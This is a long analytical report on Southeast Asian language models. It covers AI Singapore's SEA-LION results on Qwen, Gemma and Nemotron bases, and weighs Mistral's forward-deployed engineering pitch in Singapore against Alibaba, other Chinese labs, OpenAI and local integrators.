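The Qwen variant of v4 ranked first, as Alibaba had advertised five months earlier. It scored only 0.09 points higher than Qwen3 Next, a larger Alibaba model without regional training from AI Singapore. The months of work on Gemma 3 27B raised its total by 0.10 points, too little to distinguish from chance.

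AI Singapore's training improved the older base models much more, probably because they covered Southeast Asia less well. Alibaba and Google have since included more of the region's languages in their own training, which leaves less for AI Singapore to add.

A newer test of cultural understanding, whose developers include AI Singapore staff, gives a similar result for Gemma. *SEA-NLI* (2026) reports four overall averages. In all four, the Gemma variant scores within 0.7 points of unmodified Gemma 3 27B, which is ahead in one. The Qwen variant beats both in every average, by 1.5 to 5 points. Its lead could come from a better base model, better training or both.

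These totals can hide large improvements in single languages, as v4.8 shows. Its 120-billion-parameter model scored 63.44 on an updated version of SEA-HELM, against 49.30 for the unmodified Nemotron. The Burmese score rose from 4.98 to 31.35 and the Tamil score from 21.83 to 56.35, which together account for about three-fifths of the total gain. Indonesian, which Nemotron already handled well, rose by only 2.32. The smaller v4.8 model gained 4.68 points over its Nemotron base. Regional training is still worthwhile for languages that the base model's developer neglected.

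AI Singapore changed the tasks, languages and scoring method for that update, so the Nvidia version's score of 63.44 does not show that it is better than the Qwen version, which scored 60.82. The v4.5 model card gives no score and refers readers to the leaderboard.

No Mistral model was in the April top 20, where the lowest score was 49.59. Any Mistral model elsewhere on the 62-model leaderboard scored no higher than that. Mistral Large 4 came out six months later and could score higher.

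Switching to a newer base model can improve SEA-LION more than further training an old one. Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) found that Gemma 4 E2B, one of the two bases for SEA-LION v4.5, roughly matches Gemma 3 27B with a tenth of the parameters. The tests were not specific to Southeast Asia, but they explain why AI Singapore keeps moving to new bases instead of improving an old one.

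### What AI Singapore gets from Alibaba, and what it doesn't

The Qwen variants inherit Alibaba's architecture and its limits, such as how much text a model can consider at once. That limit rose from about 32,000 tokens in the v4 variant to 262,000 in v4.5, mostly because AI Singapore adopted a newer Qwen.

SEA-LION models built on Qwen also inherit its tokenizer, and a poor tokenizer is hard to fix later because the model's weights are tied to its vocabulary. The clearest evidence comes from the version built on Nvidia's Nemotron, whose tokenizer splits Khmer, Lao and Tamil text into about five times as many tokens as the previous SEA-LION tokenizer did. A Tamil document therefore takes up about five times as much of the context window and costs about five times as much to process. *SEA-LION-v4.8* concludes that training on more Tamil text can't fully make up for this. Qwen's tokenizer may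 well handle these languages better, but AI Singapore gave up control over how text is split when it stopped using its own tokenizer.

The Qwen variants also inherit much of their base model's knowledge and many of its faults. If Alibaba trained Qwen to avoid certain topics or present them in a particular way, that behavior will carry over unless later training changes it. Neither model card describes an attempt to find or remove such behavior. Distillation could reinforce it in v4.5, because that model is trained to reproduce another Qwen model's answers.

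AI Singapore warns in both model cards that "the model has not been aligned for safety" and tells developers to do their own safety fine-tuning. It also did not test whether hostile prompts could trick the models. The models may retain some of Alibaba's safety training, but AI Singapore does not vouch for it, and further training can weaken it. A ministry that wanted to release Qwen-SEA-LION for public use would therefore have to test it and add safeguards, or pay someone to do so. AI Singapore offers a partial remedy in its SEA-Guard safety filters, two of which it built on Qwen-based SEA-LION models.

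Alibaba cannot switch off the copies of Qwen that AI Singapore already has. AI Singapore pays no licence fee for Qwen. It publishes the v4 variant under the Apache 2.0 licence and v4.5 under the MIT licence, both of which allow commercial use. Some Llama and Gemma releases came with more conditions, which AI Singapore had to pass on to SEA-LION's users. Compressed to half a byte per parameter, the v4 model takes up about 16 gigabytes and fits on a good laptop.

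AI Singapore depends on someone continuing to publish better models. Alibaba was still doing so in August 2026, when it planned to release the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, which it compared with Anthropic's Fable 5, according to The Business Times' *Alibaba releases AI model with performance rivalling Anthropic’s Fable* (2026). AI Singapore has no say in whether the next Qwen is open, how large it is or which languages it covers.

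SEA-LION has alternatives to Qwen, such as Google's Gemma. *gemma4 SEA* found that Gemma 4 31B averaged 82.43 across six languages on SEA-HELM's knowledge questions alone, compared with 79.44 for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B. Both models reasoned before answering.

Switching base models is also cheap once the regional data exists. The final training of the 120-billion-parameter model took roughly 8,700 chip-hours, based on the numbers of chips and hours in the v4.8 report. At a hypothetical $3 per chip-hour, that would cost about $26,000, excluding staff, data and failed experiments. If Alibaba stopped publishing open models, AI Singapore could move its data and tests to another base model for a small part of its budget. Mistral could supply that model, but only if it handled Burmese and Tamil well enough to beat the free ones from Google and Nvidia.

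## What is Mistral's case that hands-on support wins customers?

AI Singapore has its own staff to choose a base model, retrain it and test the result. Few banks or ministries have such a team, and Mistral hopes the rest will pay to use its own. Marjorie Janiewicz made this argument to Fortune when Mistral opened its Singapore office.

### What Janiewicz claims and what she leaves open

Janiewicz told Ang that delivering an AI model takes three components: "the intelligence", which is the model itself; technology, both "underneath to deploy it" and "above to turn it into workflows and applications"; and forward-deployed engineering. She said that with Chinese models, "usually we find that one, or multiple, of those components are missing", which keeps customers from reaching production, meaning regular use in real work rather than a trial.

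At a bank that has downloaded Qwen, the weights are the intelligence. The technology underneath consists of the servers and the program that loads the weights and handles requests from hundreds of employees at once. The technology above includes the screen where an analyst opens a loan file, the link to the document store and the rules about who may see what. The engineers make these parts work together.

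Janiewicz named no Chinese company and gave no figures, so her claim is hard to check. "Usually" allows for exceptions, and a supplier that lacks only one component still fits her description. She also didn't say whether the missing part has to come from the model's developer, since a bank could buy it from a local technology company or use its own staff. Mistral's salespeople probably hear most from companies that had trouble with a Chinese model, because a company happy with Qwen has little reason to call. Their experience could be genuine but still give them too negative a view of Chinese suppliers.

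### Where forward-deployed engineering comes from

The American company Palantir coined the job title "forward deployed engineer" about twenty years ago, according to *What is a Forward Deployed Engineer, Anyway?*. Palantir's software helps armies, intelligence agencies and large businesses combine scattered data, and the company wanted software engineers who were also product experts and strategists. Marc Andrusko of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) writes that they work inside the customer's organisation, often for months, where they learn how it operates, connect systems that don't share data and build custom tools on Palantir's platform (Andrusko (2026), in *The Palantirization of everything*).

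Other companies now want to hire the same people. Employers posted more than eleven times as many of these jobs between January and August 2026 as in the same months of 2025, according to data in *One of the fastest-growing jobs in Silicon Valley* (Fore, 2026). The median advertised salary was above $188,000, compared with roughly $145,000 for ordinary software engineers. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are among those hiring, so Mistral is copying a popular method.

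Mistral divides the work among four roles, according to its *Partnering with ambitious enterprises at the frontier*. Deployment strategists run the project from start to finish. Applied AI engineers build the application, applied AI scientists handle the most advanced parts, and deployment engineers keep the system secure and running. Geoff Soon gave Young a shorter version: "Scientists do the models, the engineers do the agentic capability."

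Mistral adds scientists to Palantir's method. Palantir's engineers mostly build around a finished platform, whereas Mistral can also retrain the model itself. An independent consultant can fine-tune Qwen too, but did not train it and normally can't ask the people who did. In its listing on Amazon's cloud marketplace, Mistral AI promises that its science and product departments will support the team it sends. That support could help when a model fails in a way that only its makers can explain, but it is much less useful for problems such as a badly scanned document.

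### A bank project from first visit to running system

The bank that wants its loan files summarised on its own servers first agrees with a deployment strategist on the task and on how to judge success, because otherwise nobody could tell later whether the trial had worked. The two might decide that an analyst who now spends two hours on a file should need only 40 minutes, and that no more than one summary in 100 may leave out an important fact.

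The team then looks at the data. Loan files may contain spreadsheets, emails and poor scans in several languages, and some may be stored in an old system that the new software can't access. This step can take longer than any work on the model.

Next, the scientists run the unmodified model on perhaps 300 old files and compare its output with summaries by good analysts. This shows whether the model needs fine-tuning, continued pre-training or neither. They keep these files out of the training data, since otherwise the model could score well by having seen the answers.

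Meanwhile, the engineers build the application. It collects the documents, sends them to the model, links each statement in the summary to a page in the file and passes the draft to an analyst for approval. It also has to follow the bank's access rules, so that an employee who may not open a customer's file cannot learn its contents by asking for a summary.

Installation comes last, and the bank's security department has to approve it. If the system is air-gapped, Mistral can't repair it remotely, so somebody has to bring each update into the building and test it there. Mistral AI's job advertisement *AI Deployment Strategist, AI4Engineering* is for people who can work with customers' security teams on such installations and spend about 30% to 60% of their time travelling. The marketplace listing also includes monitoring the system's performance and teaching the customer's staff to run it.

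Most of this work would be much the same with Qwen as with a Mistral model. Only choosing and retraining the model depend heavily on who made it. Janiewicz's argument is therefore mainly about service, and it would hold even if the Chinese model were slightly better.

### Do companies fail between trial and production?

Mistral AI's *AI transformation. In your hands* says that 95% of AI initiatives "stall or fail to deliver value". It cites no study and doesn't define failure, so the figure might include a tool that thousands of employees use without saving any money as well as one that never left the laboratory. Mistral blames the failures on AI that doesn't fit the organisation using it, which is the problem it charges customers to solve.

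Others describe the same obstacle without giving a number. Andrusko writes that "a large fraction" of AI projects stall before production, often because the data is messy, the systems are hard to connect or nobody inside the company takes responsibility. Paul Farnsworth, president of the technology jobs site Dice, told Fore that companies struggle to connect models to their own data, systems and ways of working. The two explanations are plausible and consistent with each other. But a16z invests in AI companies and Dice makes its money from recruitment, and neither man supports his account with a sample of projects.

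In McKinsey's survey of Southeast Asian companies, about 54% had not moved beyond pilots. This doesn't contradict Mistral's 95%, because McKinsey counted companies and Mistral counts initiatives. A company that tried twenty projects and expanded one would be a success in McKinsey's count but add nineteen failures to Mistral's. Neither figure shows how many projects failed for lack of engineers rather than because they were bad ideas.

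Evidence that Mistral's engineers help comes mainly from its customers. Mistral says Cisco's customer service division cut the time it needs for a renewal proposal by 20%. At a Mistral event, a representative of ASML said a tool for diagnosing machine faults was "120 times faster" than the existing method, with similar accuracy (VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Vibe, expands into industrial AI*). Mistral chose both examples, and ASML is a major shareholder in Mistral.

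Even if the figures are exact, they compare a new tool with the old way of working. A buyer in Singapore needs to know whether Mistral's engineers did better than the customer's own staff or a local contractor would have done with the same model. A fair test would follow similar projects with and without the supplier's engineers and count how many were still in use a year later. None of these figures come from such a test. OCBC's experience with open models suggests that a bank with a strong technical department may not need the model developer's engineers on site. Mistral's help is probably most useful to organisations that have valuable data but few people who can build with it.

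### How Mistral earns money when the weights are free

Mensch told the investor Elad Gil that Mistral's early business was "open core" (Gil, in *Discussion w Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral AI*). Mistral gave away some models to attract developers, then charged for a platform and additional commercial models.

Published weights are not always free for a business to use. Burton and Maini's *Mistral AI* (September 2025) found that most of the models Mistral released under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence were its smaller ones. Larger models were licensed for research and other non-commercial use, and companies had to pay for commercial rights. Pixtral Large, for example, had open weights and 124 billion parameters, but a bank had to buy a licence to use it commercially.

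Licences are harder to sell when competitors give away better models. According to Sacra's *$400M/year Napoleon of sovereign AI*, DeepSeek's V3 (December 2024) and R1 (January 2025) were cheaper and more capable than other open models, and they pushed Mistral towards selling private installations, tools and engineering help. Mistral now presents this support as its advantage over Chinese developers, though it began partly as a response to them.

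Mistral's main software products for this work are Studio, for building and running agents, and Forge, for training a model on a customer's own data. In July 2026 Mensch urged companies to adopt open models and open data systems, and keep improving models with data from their own work. Stan (2026), in *Mistral CEO*, noted that this advice was also a sales pitch for Studio and Forge. Mistral also rents out dedicated computing capacity. It publishes no standard price for its engineers, so customers have to ask for a quote.

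What a customer pays for depends on where the system runs. The bank with its own servers pays for the engineers who do the work and may pay for a commercial licence and software, but it pays no charge per token. A company that uses Mistral's cloud also pays for each request its employees send.

Mistral's contracts can be large. The French shipping group CMA CGM (2025) announced a five-year partnership with Mistral, backed by 100 million euros, with a dedicated Mistral team at its Marseille headquarters and at its media company. The sum averages 20 million euros a year, though some of it may pay for things other than Mistral's services.

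Mensch told the Financial Times in February 2026 that Mistral's annualised revenue had passed $400 million, up from $20 million a year earlier, according to The Decoder's *Mistral's revenue grows 20x in one year*. The $400 million is the previous month's sales multiplied by 12, as PYMNTS's *Mistral Pushes EU AI Freedom as Revenues Top $400 Million* explains, so Mistral sold at least $33 million in one month. Actual revenue for 2025 was about $200 million, according to daily.dev's *How France’s Mistral Built A $14 Billion AI Empire*, a summary of a Forbes article. The two figures are consistent if sales rose fairly steadily over the year.

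Around 40% of Mistral's revenue comes from customers outside Europe, including in the United States (Nolan, 2026, *Europe’s AI sovereignty is under threat. Could Mistral be the answer?*). So Mistral can sell to companies with no loyalty to Europe. None of these figures shows how much revenue comes from Southeast Asia, or how much comes from each of licences, software, computing and engineers' time. That last breakdown would show how much of Mistral's business is software and how much is consulting.

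### How many customers the regional team could serve

If engineers and scientists make up 70% of the planned regional staff of 200, as they do in Singapore, there would be about 140 of them. If each project needs three to five, they could run 28 to 46 projects at once.

The team size is an assumption. Mistral's four roles suggest about four people, but one person may cover two roles or split the week between two customers. Another Mistral AI job advertisement, *Applied AI, Senior/Staff Forward Deployed Machine Learning Engineer*, describes the engineer as "individually" helping to put systems into production, so small projects may need only one engineer. A contract like CMA CGM's could need many more than five.

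The estimate of 46 is probably too high for other reasons. Some of the scientists will develop new models at the Science Hub and never visit a customer. Engineers also help with sales before a contract and with maintenance after the system is running. The estimate also relies on the 200 people Mistral plans to have in the region. It had fewer than 100 there in November 2026, enough for at most about 23 projects on the same assumptions.

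Even so, 28 to 46 projects would be a lot for Mistral, which had just over 125 business customers worldwide in September, but very few for a region with thousands of banks, insurers, hospitals and government agencies. Mistral will have to choose customers that can pay enough to cover its engineers' salaries. At the median American salary in Fore's article, four engineers cost about $750,000 a year, so a six-month project would cost Mistral about $375,000 before travel, office space or any profit. Salaries in Singapore may differ, but a small lender in Surabaya is unlikely to spend anything near that on summarising loan files.

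The method therefore suits large banks, manufacturers, defence agencies and ministries, where one successful system can save millions or where the data is too sensitive to send elsewhere. Smaller companies will more likely download a model, follow the published instructions and hire a local programmer if they get stuck. Mistral could reach them through software or local partners, but not by sending a team to each one. Chinese open models could keep spreading among thousands of these users even if Mistral won every large contract it bid for.

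### The consulting objection

A software company can sell the same program thousands of times, but it can sell an engineer's week only once. Andrusko warns of a "services trap", in which a supplier builds something different for every customer and ends up with more systems than it can maintain or upgrade. Its sales may look excellent for the first few years, but then it needs more engineers for each new contract, and its investors own a consulting firm instead of the software company they thought they had bought.

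Palantir avoided this, he argues, because its engineers assemble each customer's system from the same ready-made parts. It also had patient investors, and its early customers in defence and intelligence would pay a great deal for something that worked. Palantir shows that the method can grow into a very large business. Its revenue rose 93% to $1.94 billion in its latest quarter before September 2026. But it took about two decades to reach that size, and Andrusko doubts that most imitators can hire enough engineers who are equally good with code and customers.

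He was writing about start-ups in general, and his employer has a stake in Mistral. Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* lists a16z among the existing investors in the September 2026 round. Mistral meets most of his conditions for sending engineers to customers. It sells to a small number of large organisations, many of them heavily regulated, and some of its work is critical to them. It does less well on his condition that customers have similar needs, because a bank's loan system and a robot maker's vision model share little beyond the tools used to train and run them.

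Part of Mistral's reply is that it can reuse work from one customer on the next. In its advertisement for a deployment strategist, the company asks for "reusable assets, best practices, and playbooks" that can help it expand. If the first bank takes four people six months, that is 24 person-months of work. If half of what they build also fits the second bank, that project needs only 12, and the same team can then serve twice as many banks in the same time. Andrusko would check for this by asking whether engineers spend less effort on an established customer by the third year. Mistral's revenue figures don't show whether they do, because sales can rise just as fast when a company hires more people.

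Paul Murphy, the first investor to join Mistral's board, defends the strategy by arguing that large companies care most about whether AI solves a business problem, and that for many uses "you actually don't need to be at the frontier" (Butcher, 2026, *Mistral’s first investor says it is “uniquely positioned” as a Western counterpart*). He expects pre-trained models to become interchangeable and more of the value to come from fine-tuning, reasoning and the applications built on top. On this view, engineering services are part of the product, as are data centres and the software for running models.

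Murphy's reply explains why customers might want engineers, but not how Mistral avoids needing more of them for every sale. FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l'industrie de l'IA* (2026) describes the related difficulty Mistral now faces in making research, computing and applications work together without taking on the full burdens of all three businesses. Training the customer's staff, as Mistral promises to do, frees its engineers for the next project, but a bank that can run and improve the system itself also has less reason to keep paying.

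Murphy's prediction also poses a risk to Mistral. If one good model can easily replace another, the people who install models become more valuable, but they don't have to work for the company that trained the model. A bank could use Qwen for free and pay someone else to deploy it.

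## Do Chinese providers lack the support that Mistral sells?

The bank could buy support directly from Alibaba, whose cloud division has had its international headquarters in Singapore since 2015 and sells software and engineering help along with Qwen. Janiewicz's claim that Chinese models usually lack one or more of the three components is therefore weak for Alibaba, at least for customers willing to use its cloud. The claim probably holds for Zhipu, DeepSeek and Moonshot, which mostly publish weights and sell access to hosted models.

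### Alibaba's data centres and software

Alibaba started its cloud service in Kuala Lumpur in October 2017. According to Alibaba Cloud (2026), it opened two data centres in Johor in June 2026, which gave it five in Malaysia, its largest presence in Southeast Asia. ServerNews' *Alibaba запустила шестой ЦОД в Малайзии* (2026) reports that a sixth opened in November. Alibaba also has data centres in Indonesia and the Philippines.

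Data centre locations matter to a bank that must keep its loan files in the country. Alibaba offers Qwen3.7-Max, its newest model as of May 2026, from its Singapore data centres. The regional option that Mistral launched in August covered only Europe and the United States.

Alibaba can also afford to spend far more on customers than Mistral. Its cloud sales to outside customers reached about $7 billion in the quarter to September 2026, up 64% from a year earlier, according to ServerNews. Mistral hopes to reach an annual sales rate of $1 billion by the end of 2026. Most of Alibaba's sales are presumably in China, but it can spend the money on engineers anywhere.

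Janiewicz's second component is technology, and Alibaba sells a lot of it. Customers use its Model Studio platform to send requests to models and build applications on them. In May 2026, at its first international Qwen conference, Alibaba Cloud (2026) introduced a set of tools in Singapore for building and running agents. It planned to release similar products in Malaysia in the second half of the year, including one that isolates an agent from the rest of a company's systems in case it misbehaves. In September, Alibaba Cloud (2026) added Smart Studio, for businesses that want to resell model access under their own brand. Alibaba says Smart Studio processes up to 505% more than standard open-source software on the same hardware.

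However, Alibaba designed most of these products for its own cloud, so they do little for a bank that wants to run Qwen on servers in its own building. Alibaba's cloud also offers proprietary Qwen models alongside the open ones, so a customer that came for open weights could end up building on a model it can't download.

### Alibaba's engineers and their customers

Alibaba's engineers have worked closely with at least one very large customer in the region, Indonesia's GoTo, in a partnership that began in September 2024. By June 2025 the two companies had moved the systems of GoTo's finance arm, which runs the payment service GoPay, to Alibaba's data centres in Jakarta, according to Alibaba Cloud (2025). The following month, Alibaba Cloud (2025) announced that they had also moved the group's main data platform, which holds tens of petabytes, in six months and without interrupting the business.

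"We worked as one team," GoTo's technology chief, William Xiong, says in Computer Weekly's *How GoTos high stakes cloud shift is powering Its AI future*. He partly credits GoTo's thousands of engineers, a workforce few Indonesian companies have. The project also involved moving databases and servers, not deploying a language model. It is good evidence that Alibaba can support a customer through a difficult migration, but weaker evidence that Alibaba can do what Mistral promises the bank.

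Malaysia's YTL is a closer match. Alibaba says its AI scientists and architects worked with YTL AI Labs, and that the partnership produced the ILMU models, which YTL markets as home-grown. This work has reached production. One resulting product, Ryt AI, lets customers of Malaysia's Ryt Bank carry out transactions by describing them in ordinary language instead of going through menus, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Singapore taps Alibaba Cloud to power Sea-Lion model*.

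Alibaba's account of the YTL work comes from a press release that includes a friendly quotation from the head of YTL AI Labs. It is unclear how many Alibaba scientists took part, whether they worked in YTL's offices, and whether ILMU contains any of Qwen's weights. But if the account is roughly right, Alibaba supplied one customer with all three of Janiewicz's components, including scientists, which Mistral presents as its own speciality.

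Smaller customers get less support. The Indonesian delivery company Lion Parcel uses a Qwen model on Alibaba's Model Studio to read finance documents that its staff used to type in by hand. Its head of IT, Probosetyo Krishna, says this is faster, cheaper and more accurate, but gives no figures. Alibaba describes a managed platform that charges per token, and doesn't mention any engineers working at Lion Parcel's offices. Lion Parcel may not have needed them for a standard task such as reading invoices.

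In July 2025 Alibaba also opened an "AI Global Competency Center" in Singapore, designed to support more than 5,000 businesses and 100,000 developers with free model use, prepared datasets and personalised help. CDO Magazine's *Alibaba Cloud Launches Global AI Innovation Hub in Singapore* (2025) calls it a virtual hub. Alibaba could not give that many businesses anything like Mistral's service. Giving each of the 5,000 businesses four engineers for six months would take 10,000 engineers a full year, whereas giving each one day of help would take about 23 engineers a year.

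A training programme that Alibaba announced in Singapore in May 2026 is also meant for small users. Alibaba, a trade-union technology association and the data-centre company STT GDC plan to teach practical AI skills to more than 1,000 small firms and students in one year. Alibaba Cloud says the first intake will be up to 200 union members, and the partners will run workshops where participants apply the tools to real business problems. NTUC (2026), the union federation, gives the target as "up to" 1,000 and includes developers in that number. It also promises "implementation support", which could range from a telephone helpline to visits from an engineer.

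Such firms can't afford Mistral's engineers, but Alibaba can charge them little for staff training because some of them will later rent its cloud.

Alibaba's weakness is therefore fairly narrow. Its announcements don't give the number of engineers who work with customers in Southeast Asia, and they name companies but no ministries as customers. A defence agency that wanted to run Qwen on an air-gapped network could easily find Alibaba's usual products unsuitable. Janiewicz may have such customers in mind, but then her claim should be about how Alibaba prefers to deliver its models, since it has all three components to sell.

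### Tencent, Huawei and the limits on Chinese expansion

Tencent, the company behind WeChat, also publishes open-weight models and works for GoTo. In a five-year agreement, Tencent (2024) promised that its service and architecture experts would work with GoTo's engineers. In June 2025, GoTo moved the more than 1,000 small programs behind its on-demand services to Tencent's cloud in under five hours, according to *3 Lessons from the China-Indonesia AI Frontier* (Towson, 2026). Tencent has paid Towson as a consultant, and it paid for his trip to the Jakarta forum he was writing about.

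In August 2026 Tencent Cloud (2026) announced plans for its first group of data centres in Malaysia, also in Johor, and for a project with Universiti Teknologi Malaysia to train more than 1,000 people over several years.

Janiewicz's claim is harder to judge for Huawei. Towson writes that Huawei's cloud business is expanding in Southeast Asia but concentrates on hardware and data centres. Huawei also began publishing a new family of open-weight models, openPangu 2.0, in June 2026, so it has both models and the hardware to run them. But it is unclear whether it has many engineers in the region who build AI applications with customers.

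The Chinese cloud companies may also have less experience with local customers than their long presence suggests. *Chinese cloud providers race to meet surging global AI demand* (Ma, 2026) cites Chen Jing, a researcher at a Chinese technology think tank, as saying that they were only now moving beyond Chinese businesses abroad to compete for local ones. A Chinese factory in Vietnam can often use the same software and support staff as its parent company, but a Vietnamese bank needs people who know its regulator and speak its language.

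Sending forward-deployed engineers from China can be difficult. Gunja Gargeshwari, an executive at the data company Bright Data, said that researchers at some of his Chinese customers can't leave the country without telling the government, which makes local employees in Singapore "a necessity" (Ang (2026), *Both U.S. and Chinese AI firms are setting up shop in Singapore*). This is one supplier's second-hand account, but it would help explain why Chinese technology companies were offering $150,000 to $273,000 a year for Singapore-based staff with doctorates in AI, as Ang also reports. Forward-deployed engineers must be able to travel to the customer, so a rule like this would hurt a Chinese supplier more than a French one.

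American export controls are another obstacle. ServerNews reports that $480 million in funding for a Malaysian data centre meant for ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, stalled after the United States tightened rules on chip exports to Singapore and Malaysia. Alibaba opened its sixth Malaysian site anyway, and expects to replace more foreign chips with its own over time.

### Zhipu, DeepSeek and Moonshot

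A bank that chose one of these laboratories would get a very good model. *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* (Lim and Wen, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 rivalled the leading American models on several tests when Moonshot launched it in Shanghai in July 2026. The bank could download the weights or pay the laboratory for each request.

Zhipu publishes weights and also sells access through its own platform. In September 2026 it announced an option under which it keeps none of the customer's data, one of the strictest privacy arrangements from a major Chinese developer, according to *Zhipu AI ramps up efforts for data privacy* (2026) in the state newspaper China Daily. This answers a common objection to hosted Chinese models, though the customer has to trust Zhipu to keep the promise. The option doesn't connect the model to the bank's document store.

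Zhipu also relies on other companies to run its models. SCX.ai, an Australian computing provider, agreed to offer the GLM models from its own machines as Zhipu's preferred partner in the country (Telecompaper's *SCX.ai partners with Z.ai to host GLM models on Australian infrastructure*). The agreement gives SCX.ai's customers early access to new models and keeps the processing in Australia. Zhipu could reach Southeast Asian customers through similar agreements without opening an office.

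Little is reliably known about the three laboratories' staff and contracts in Southeast Asia. None has a cloud business like Alibaba's to fund customer visits, and a laboratory that earns its money by selling tokens has little reason to spend six months on one bank's loan files. Janiewicz's description therefore fits them best. The lack of support may not bother them much, because their models can spread through companies that already have engineers.

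### Support from someone other than the maker

Even Towson, who is enthusiastic about Chinese AI, writes that companies struggle to use agents on a large scale because they first have to reorganize their work around them. He and Janiewicz agree that somebody has to do this reorganizing. But with an open-weight model, that person doesn't have to work for the model's developer, which is a bigger problem for Mistral's argument than anything Alibaba does.

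Some companies in Singapore already provide this support. NCS, for example, installs AI systems inside its clients' networks and can use Qwen for them. A bank with its own servers can therefore get support from NCS that Alibaba's cloud products don't provide.

VisionTech, a much smaller Singapore company, uses Qwen as one of the main models in the sales and customer-service bots it builds for other businesses. Its chief executive, Lim Hui Jie, said in Alibaba's 2025 announcement that Qwen was better than other models at switching between languages such as English, Chinese and Malay during a conversation, and that this helped VisionTech "fast-track deployments". Renting servers from Alibaba also cut VisionTech's infrastructure costs by more than 25%. A shop that buys one of its bots gets a Chinese model, the software around it and support from a local company, and may never learn which model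 it is using.

More such help is on the way. In May 2026 Temus, a digital services company backed by Singapore's state investor Temasek, set up a unit to move AI from experiments into regular use, a service Mistral also sells. Temus is hiring and training 50 specialists, according to EDB, Singapore's Economic Development Board. Its early projects include an agent for an investment company and a system that manages sales leads for a telecoms provider. Temus has no model of its own to promote, but EDB doesn't mention which models it uses, so this is evidence that more engineers are becoming available, but not that customers want Qwen.

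Some customers don't need a provider's support. OCBC runs more than 30 tools on open models with its own staff, and GoTo, which has thousands of engineers, could presumably do the same.

Mistral also accepts that a company can sell support for a model it didn't make. Its platform carries Zhipu's GLM-5.2, and customers that choose that model pay Mistral to support it.

Buying the model and the application from one supplier still has one advantage. Suppose the bank's summaries start leaving out the guarantor of a loan. NCS might suspect the model, but Alibaba owes nothing to a bank that downloaded Qwen for free, so the bank would depend on NCS to work around the fault. If the bank had a contract with Mistral, that company would be responsible whether the fault lay in the model or the application. How much that is worth depends on the contract and on how often the model is at fault.

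### Does deep retraining need the maker?

Mistral's answer to the integrators, as Geoff Soon put it, is that engineers at other firms typically only fine-tune models. By this argument, the bank needs Mistral if its task requires deeper changes.

Organizations can continue pre-training a model they did not make, as AI Singapore did with Qwen3-32B. During later training, it and Alibaba increased the share of translation and mixed-language exercises to help the model handle informal chat in which people switch between English and a local language. AI Singapore had technical help from Alibaba, but Thailand's SCB 10X has further trained models from four developers, including Mistral.

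The bank would probably need much less data than the 100 billion tokens AI Singapore used. If it had 10 million pages of old contracts and loan files, at 500 tokens a page, it could supply 5 billion tokens. That is a twentieth of AI Singapore's total, so a team that can handle AI Singapore's data can also handle the bank's.

A model's maker does have advantages over outsiders in adapting it. To preserve the model's existing knowledge, Mistral can mix its original training data into the new text, while an outsider has to guess what that data looked like, as AI Singapore did with Gemma. Mistral can also give its next model a different tokenizer. That would be the only proper fix for a Tamil-language publisher whose text the current model splits badly, though the publisher would have to wait for the new model.

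Few customers will need the support that Mistral sells. Most office tasks call for fine-tuning, good access to documents and careful testing, and companies other than the model's developer can provide all three. AI Singapore went further with Qwen3-32B, but this raised the model's score by only about two points out of 100 on AI Singapore's own benchmark.

Soon's argument is stronger as a point about scarce skills. AI Singapore had government money and its own researchers, and a typical integrator has neither. If a bank did want continued pre-training, Mistral might be one of very few companies in Singapore able to do it, whichever model the bank started from. Several other companies are trying to hire the same kind of people, and Mistral's advantage will shrink if they succeed.

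### OpenAI and the other Western laboratories

OpenAI opened its regional office in Singapore in 2024, two years before Mistral opened its headquarters there. In May 2026 it committed more than 300 million Singapore dollars (234 million US dollars) to an applied AI laboratory there, its first outside the United States. The laboratory will work on public services, finance, health care and digital infrastructure, so it will approach many of the same ministries and banks as Mistral. According to Ang, OpenAI also intends to make Singapore one of its hubs for forward-deployed engineers.

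OpenAI's S$300 million commitment to Singapore alone is larger than Mistral's worldwide 2025 revenue of about $200 million. But OpenAI did not say how long it would take to spend the money, and spreading it over ten years would be a much smaller effort than spending it in three.

The two companies' hiring plans are closer in size. OpenAI's agreement with Singapore's digital ministry covers its training programme for forward-deployed engineers and more than 200 technical jobs over a few years. If Mistral reached its planned 200 staff in Asia-Pacific, about 140 would be engineers and scientists. Its technical team in the region could be comparable to OpenAI's for a while if it hires on schedule.

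OpenAI is preparing for more people than that. It was negotiating for five floors of Shaw Tower, about 100,000 square feet, according to a Business Times headline linked from Young's article. At 150 square feet per person, the space would hold more than 650 people.

Google DeepMind has also set up an applied AI laboratory in Singapore. By June 2026, Anthropic was advertising jobs there in finance, product support and economic research, none of which involve installing systems at a customer's office. More than 40 AI companies opened or expanded offices in Singapore during 2026, according to *Singapore Emerges As Asia’s AI Hub As Anthropic And Mistral Expand Operations* (Faridi, 2026). Singapore is a small country, and OpenAI, Temus and Mistral alone want to add a total of roughly 300 engineers and other technical staff there, so Mistral may find it harder to hire engineers than to sell their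 time.

The American laboratories differ from Mistral in the models their engineers install. Lim and Wen note that the best American models are mostly closed, while comparable Chinese ones are mostly open. An OpenAI engineer can help a bank that is willing to send its loan files to a hosted model, but not one that insists on holding the weights. For a bank that wants the weights, Mistral's closest competitor may well be a local company, such as NCS, that installs Qwen.

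| Provider | Model access | Software | Engineers on site | Presence in the region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Open weights; open and proprietary models in its cloud | Model Studio, agent tools, data platforms | Close work with GoTo and YTL; number unknown | International headquarters in Singapore; six data centres in Malaysia, others in Indonesia and the Philippines |
| Tencent | Open weights | Cloud platform and agents | Experts work with GoTo's engineers | Cloud customers in Indonesia; Johor data centres announced in August 2026 |
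| Huawei | Open weights | Cloud platform | Unclear | Expanding, mainly in hardware and data centres |
| Zhipu | Open weights; hosted access | Platform for model access | Unclear | Unclear; a partner runs its models in Australia |
| DeepSeek | Open weights; hosted access | Mainly model access | Unclear | Unclear |
| Moonshot | Open weights; hosted access | Mainly model access | Unclear | Unclear |
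| OpenAI | Mostly closed, hosted models | Platform for applications and agents | Yes; more than 200 technical jobs planned in Singapore | Office since 2024; S$300 million laboratory |
| Mistral | Open weights, some needing a paid licence; hosted access | Studio and Forge | Yes; about 140 engineers and scientists if it reaches 200 staff | Asia-Pacific headquarters since November 2026 |

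## What has Mistral built for Singapore so far?

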